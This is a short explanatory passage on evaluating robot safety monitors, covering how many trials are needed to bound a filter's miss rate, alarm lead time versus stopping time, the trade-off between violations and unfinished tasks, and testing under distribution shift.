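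Estimating how often a monitor misses violations requires enough dangerous trials. The infrared filter's 20 successes out of 20 are encouraging, but they show only that its failure rate is probably below 14%. The trials should also include plans chosen by the robot's actual planner.

Testers should compare each alarm's lead time with the time the robot needs to reach a safe state, and count the alarm as a miss if the lead time is shorter. Suppose an arm takes half a second to stop, and three alarms come 2.0, 0.1 and 0.1 seconds before impact. The average lead time is 0.73 seconds, which is longer than the stopping time, but two of the three alarms come too late for the arm to stop.

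A monitor that prevents accidents can still be impractical if it often stops the system needlessly. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, which overrides actions whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. Lowering SQRL's limit from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced violations from 28% to 22% of trials but raised unfinished tasks from 4% to 70%. Testers should report the accident rate, unfinished tasks and stops per hour together, all measured at the same threshold.

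Evaluators should measure all these figures again under distribution shift, testing changes in appearance and physics separately. The Skittles filter failed when the bag was stiffer, but it would have passed a test that changed only the bag's colour.
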